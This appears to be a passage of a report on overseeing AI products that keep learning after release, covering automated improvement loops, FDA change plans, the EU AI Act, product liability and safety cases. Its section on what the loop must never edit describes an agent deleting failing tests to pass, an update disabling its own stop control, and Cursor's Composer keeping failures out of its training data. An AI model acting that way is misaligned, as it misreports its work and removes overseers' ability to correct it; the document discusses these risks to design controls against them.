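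A reviewer can find a false customs rule in twenty minutes of reading, but only a large comparison would detect a one-point fall in the resolved share. The reviewer also needs the power to stop a release. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o, but the company gave more weight to good test results and released it.

### The arguments for and against full automation

Amjad Masad of Replit has made the plainest case for automation. He describes a loop that finds faults and starts experiments on its own every night, although in Replit's written account engineers decide what to launch. The longer a fix waits for approval, the more customers encounter the fault. The reviewer figures strengthen this argument, since a hurried reviewer may add delay without much protection.

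*AI is eating the AI engineering loop* (Verheyden, 2026) argues against handing the whole loop to agents. Verheyden, who works for Langfuse, a maker of software for monitoring AI products, agrees that agents can now do nearly every step. But she objects that they work towards a target that is incomplete from the start and becomes outdated. People's idea of a good answer develops as they read real conversations, and an agent that reads only what existing checks have flagged will keep missing whatever those checks leave out. At Langfuse, an agent used an automatic score to improve a set of instructions. Verheyden warns that if the score is wrong, such an agent quickly moves in the wrong direction.

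Verheyden would fully automate the recording of traces and leave experiments to agents by default. For monitoring, test sets and grading, she would let agents do most of the work while people read a regular sample and correct the results. She gives no measurements of how well this works, and Langfuse benefits if developers keep looking at traces. This division of work mainly concerns quality, so it would help the delivery company keep its answers clear but doesn't determine who may raise the refund limit.

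Both positions let agents find faults and write fixes, so they are closer than they first appear. The harder disagreement is about who decides what counts as an improvement. The company can choose a greeting solely by comparing handovers, but the same comparison would favour generous refunds, so a person has to set the refund limit.

### What the loop must never edit

An automated loop needs a few parts that it can't change, however good its results are:

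- **Its tests.** An agent that can delete a failing test can pass without fixing anything.
- **Its limits.** These include the refund cap, the range of permitted settings and the list of changes that need a person's approval.
- **Its logs.** Staff need a complete record to find affected customers and work out which version gave them bad advice.
- **Its stop control.** A faulty update must not be able to disable the means of removing it.

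The company should enforce the ban through access rights, not through an instruction to the agent. It can let the agent's account submit changes but not merge them, and add log entries but not alter old ones. Hidden tests can run on a separate server that returns only a result. A change to any of the four parts should need two people, neither of whom can grant the agent access alone.

The loop can still suggest new tests, as Replit's agent does. The delivery company can check and accept them, but should never let the loop remove a test or lower a pass mark. Similarly, if a model that grades answers adjusts itself to recent feedback, a person should approve each new version. Otherwise, the standard could change along with the product.

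Access rights don't prevent every indirect change. Cursor's Composer never edited its reward, yet its broken tool calls kept failures out of the training data. The company should therefore count how many cases reach each test and log. If graded customs answers fall from 100 a day to 60 while customers ask as many questions as before, someone should find the missing 40, even if all 60 passed.

A stop control also needs a workable fallback. If the company switched the assistant off, staff would have to handle all 10,000 daily conversations, which would take 833 hours a day at five minutes each. A better first step is to freeze all learning and return to the anchor version with the current documents. Staff can then turn off individual tools, such as refunds, and shut down the whole assistant only if that isn't enough.

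### Approving future changes to a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal procedure for approving limits on changes. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, it can ask the FDA to authorise the device and a set of future changes together. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from 18 August 2025, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The FDA (2024) announced the first final version in December 2024.

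A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, with the pass marks fixed in advance. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

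For the invented bedside alarm, the description might allow retraining for new models of the same sensor. The protocol could require the new version to catch at least 90% of emergencies in 2,000 admissions that clinicians have checked, with no more false alarms than the current version. The impact assessment would have to cover what happens if the new sensor reads slightly high in some patients. If a retrained version caught only 88%, the manufacturer couldn't release it under the plan. An alarm for children would be outside the plan, so the manufacturer would have to go back to the FDA.

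A manufacturer that keeps to the plan can make the listed changes without further FDA authorisation, according to Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications*. It must still document each change and the analysis behind it.

In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance with a plan for later changes, an early example of this approach. The software shows medical staff, even those with little ultrasound experience, how to move the probe to get usable images of the heart. The FDA's rules for this type of device require a protocol that sets out what size of change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, along with the measures and pass marks for testing changes.

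Improving in approved steps is different from learning continuously in use. The FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025, but none is publicly known to retrain a model shared by all patients while clinicians are using it. The iLet insulin pump, which the FDA cleared in 2023, comes closer to continuous learning because it keeps adjusting doses to its user's glucose readings. But the rules for those adjustments stay the same, and a mistake in what the pump learns about one user doesn't spread to others.

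A change plan depends on reliable test data. If earlier warnings have distorted the alarm's records, a retrained version could pass the tests for the wrong reason. The protocol should therefore require records of treatment as well as outcomes.

### When a change makes a new system under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act also lets a provider (the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name) plan changes in advance. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as medical devices that need an outside assessment or software that screens job applicants. Before releasing one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Ordinary customer support isn't on the high-risk list, so these rules wouldn't apply to the delivery assistant unless the company also used it for something like choosing which couriers to hire.

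Article 3(23), whose official text appears in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines a substantial modification. In short form, a change after release is substantial if it is

unplanned AND (it affects compliance OR it changes the intended purpose)

where "unplanned" means that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee it. An unplanned new colour for a button is not substantial, because it meets neither of the conditions in brackets.

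Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same customer keeps using the system. For high-risk systems that continue to learn, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the purpose of the rule, adds that the assessment must have covered those changes.

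This resembles the FDA's plan, but often no outside body approves it. Under Article 43, the provider carries out the assessment itself for seven of the eight areas in the Act's list of high-risk uses, including employment. A company that sells hiring software could therefore write its own plan for learning and assess it too, although authorities can investigate later. The provider may need an independent assessor, which the Act calls a notified body, only for biometric systems on that list. Medical devices follow the assessment procedure in their own legislation.

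How much a plan may cover is still uncertain. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer whose hiring software ranks applicants. If the retailer retrains the software on the latest twelve months of applications, its accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. If the supplier replaces the underlying language model, the software's predictions may change a great deal. Whether the plan covers either change depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated, and the provider can choose how broadly to write that assessment.

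A plan that specifies only "retraining on new data" would permit almost any change. A stricter plan could require each retrained version to keep every group's shortlisting rate within two percentage points of that group's rate under the assessed version, unless the applicants' qualifications have changed. An assessor could check that condition, and comparing each version with the assessed one would also detect many small shifts that add up.

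CERRE also describes a hospital where four systems from different suppliers depend on each other. The first rates patients' risk before surgery, and a later one uses that rating to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. If a planned update makes the first system more accurate but halves the number of patients it rates as high-risk, the ward system will use less sensitive alarms for more patients, although nobody has changed it or tested it with the new ratings. The update may not be a substantial modification of either system, so someone has to test them together. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported CERRE's project and could all benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification, but these examples don't depend on that definition.

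### Feedback loops and the postponed dates

For high-risk systems that learn from use, Article 15(4), in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires providers to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain. For example, if police used the patrol software that kept sending officers to the same area, its provider would have to address the influence of earlier patrols on the records.

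The article doesn't say how much bias may remain or how long a provider must look for it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's robustness rules. Other parts of the article are easier to apply to a product that learns. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, so an update that takes accuracy below the published figure is a clear warning sign. The provider must also protect training data against poisoning where appropriate.

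None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. It also lets the Commission limit some requirements for regulated products, including those in Article 15, if other EU laws already give equal or better protection.

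High-risk systems already on the market before those dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except for systems for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. The amended text says "significant changes in their designs", not "substantial modification". The difference matters for a product that retrains every week, because its design might stay the same for years while its behaviour changes a good deal. The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Until they settle the question, a provider would be unwise to assume that weekly retraining never counts as a design change.

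### Who pays when a product learns something harmful

A company can follow every approval rule and still have to pay for harm. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new rules on liability for defective products, including software and AI systems provided as an online service. It will apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

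Under Article 7 of the directive, a court that judges whether a product was defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. According to its introduction, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. Under Article 11, manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if software or an update within their control caused it. The introduction expressly applies this exception to machine-learning algorithms.

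Suppose the delivery assistant learns from grateful customers to say that refrigerated medicine is still safe after a day in a warm van. A patient believes it, takes the medicine and becomes seriously ill. If the company controls the assistant's updates, it couldn't defend itself by showing that the first version gave the right advice. It might still argue that the harm came from information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product, rather than from a software defect, but a court would have to decide that.

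If the patient makes a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective, unless the company can rebut the presumption. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The version records that the company keeps for rollbacks would therefore also help it show what the assistant had learned by that day.

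The directive covers only injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. The customer with the €90 jacket has lost only money and time, so she would have to rely on other law, such as contract law. A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. Member states may remove this defence. A manufacturer that keeps updating a product still controls it, so it has to follow new research.

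Claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on the market, but learning can restart that period, because a substantially modified product counts as new. If continuous learning causes the modification, the new period starts when the modification actually happens. That date may be hard to find after hundreds of small updates, which is another reason to keep comparing versions with an anchor. Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that a later substantial modification can also bring an older product under the new rules. Under the directive, a better version doesn't by itself make the previous one defective, so fixing a fault won't automatically count against a company.

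### Cars and banks

UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU applies to all new cars, requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must check whether it affects anything the authorities approved for that vehicle type. If it does, the manufacturer may need further approval before releasing it. The manufacturer must also keep records of which software each approved vehicle has. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or a safe state.

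These records work only if cars with the same version number run the same software. If each car kept changing the weights of its driving model, two cars with the same number could soon behave differently, and a test of one wouldn't apply to the other. A manufacturer can avoid this by collecting data from many cars, training one new version and releasing it as an ordinary update.

Bank supervisors sort changes in a similar way. Under EU rules dating from 2014, a bank needs its supervisor's permission for material changes to the models it uses to calculate how much capital it must hold. It must notify the supervisor of smaller changes, before or after making them, depending on their importance. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for managing models, in force since May 2024, apply to models that recalibrate themselves as well as to fixed ones.

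It is hard to decide when a self-recalibrating model's many small adjustments add up to a material change. Suppose a model of loan defaults adjusts itself every day and lowers the capital requirement by 0.02% each time. No single adjustment would attract attention, but after 250 working days the requirement would be 4.9% lower. A bank can limit the total change since the last full validation, just as the delivery company can limit the total loss since its anchor version.

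### Safety reports for models that keep changing

General AI services have no equivalent of the FDA's change plan. Developers usually publish a safety report, often called a system card, that describes tests of a named release. But Cursor's five-hour cycle could produce nearly five new checkpoints of its Composer model in a day, not counting any changes to the model's instructions.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, signatories are expected to update the safety report on their most capable models at least every six months, or sooner if the report's reasoning no longer holds. A service that updates its model every five hours would make about 880 updates in that time. Most would be too small to need a report, but nobody can tell from the model's name when their combined effect has become large. California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models) requires a new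 report when a model is substantially modified, which leaves the same problem of telling when many small changes add up to a substantial one.

The AI Act defines a substantial modification by comparing a system with the version that went through its first conformity assessment. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment and no single intended purpose, so the comparison has no fixed starting point.

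OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic and systemic risks under the Californian and EU laws. It applies to covered models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight. That scope makes sense for dangers such as large cyberattacks, but an update that makes a product flatter users or give more bad advice about refunds could harm many people without coming near that level of risk.

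One possible response is a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to both the development of AI systems, including training, and their release. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs.

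This could suit a product that learns, because the argument can cover the process that creates new versions instead of only one finished version. It would set out which data may be used for training, how much the behaviour may change, which tests must pass and what would stop the training run. A reviewer could then approve those conditions once and check that each update meets them.

Test results alone couldn't support such an argument. A service that updates every five hours makes 1,752 updates a year. To keep the yearly chance of a serious failure below 5%, the chance per update would have to be below about 0.003%. But a year without a serious failure would show only that the chance per update is probably below 0.17%. So the argument would have to rest mainly on limits that hold whatever the model learns, such as a refund tool that can't pay more than €100 without staff approval.

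OpenAI's proposal has other limits. It is not a legal duty, and a developer that writes its own safety case has a reason to overlook its weak points. A large training run ends, but learning from use can continue for years, and changes in customers, laws or attackers may invalidate an assumption the safety case depends on. A safety case for a training run also doesn't cover what happens afterwards, when the service stores a false note or someone edits its instructions.

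The delivery company could write a modest version for its own assistant. It would state what the assistant may never do, who can change each part and how far any version may fall below the anchor. An appendix would list every release, including changes to memory and instructions, with the date and the person or program that approved it. Each limit would also need a named person who must stop the learning loop if the assistant breaks that limit.
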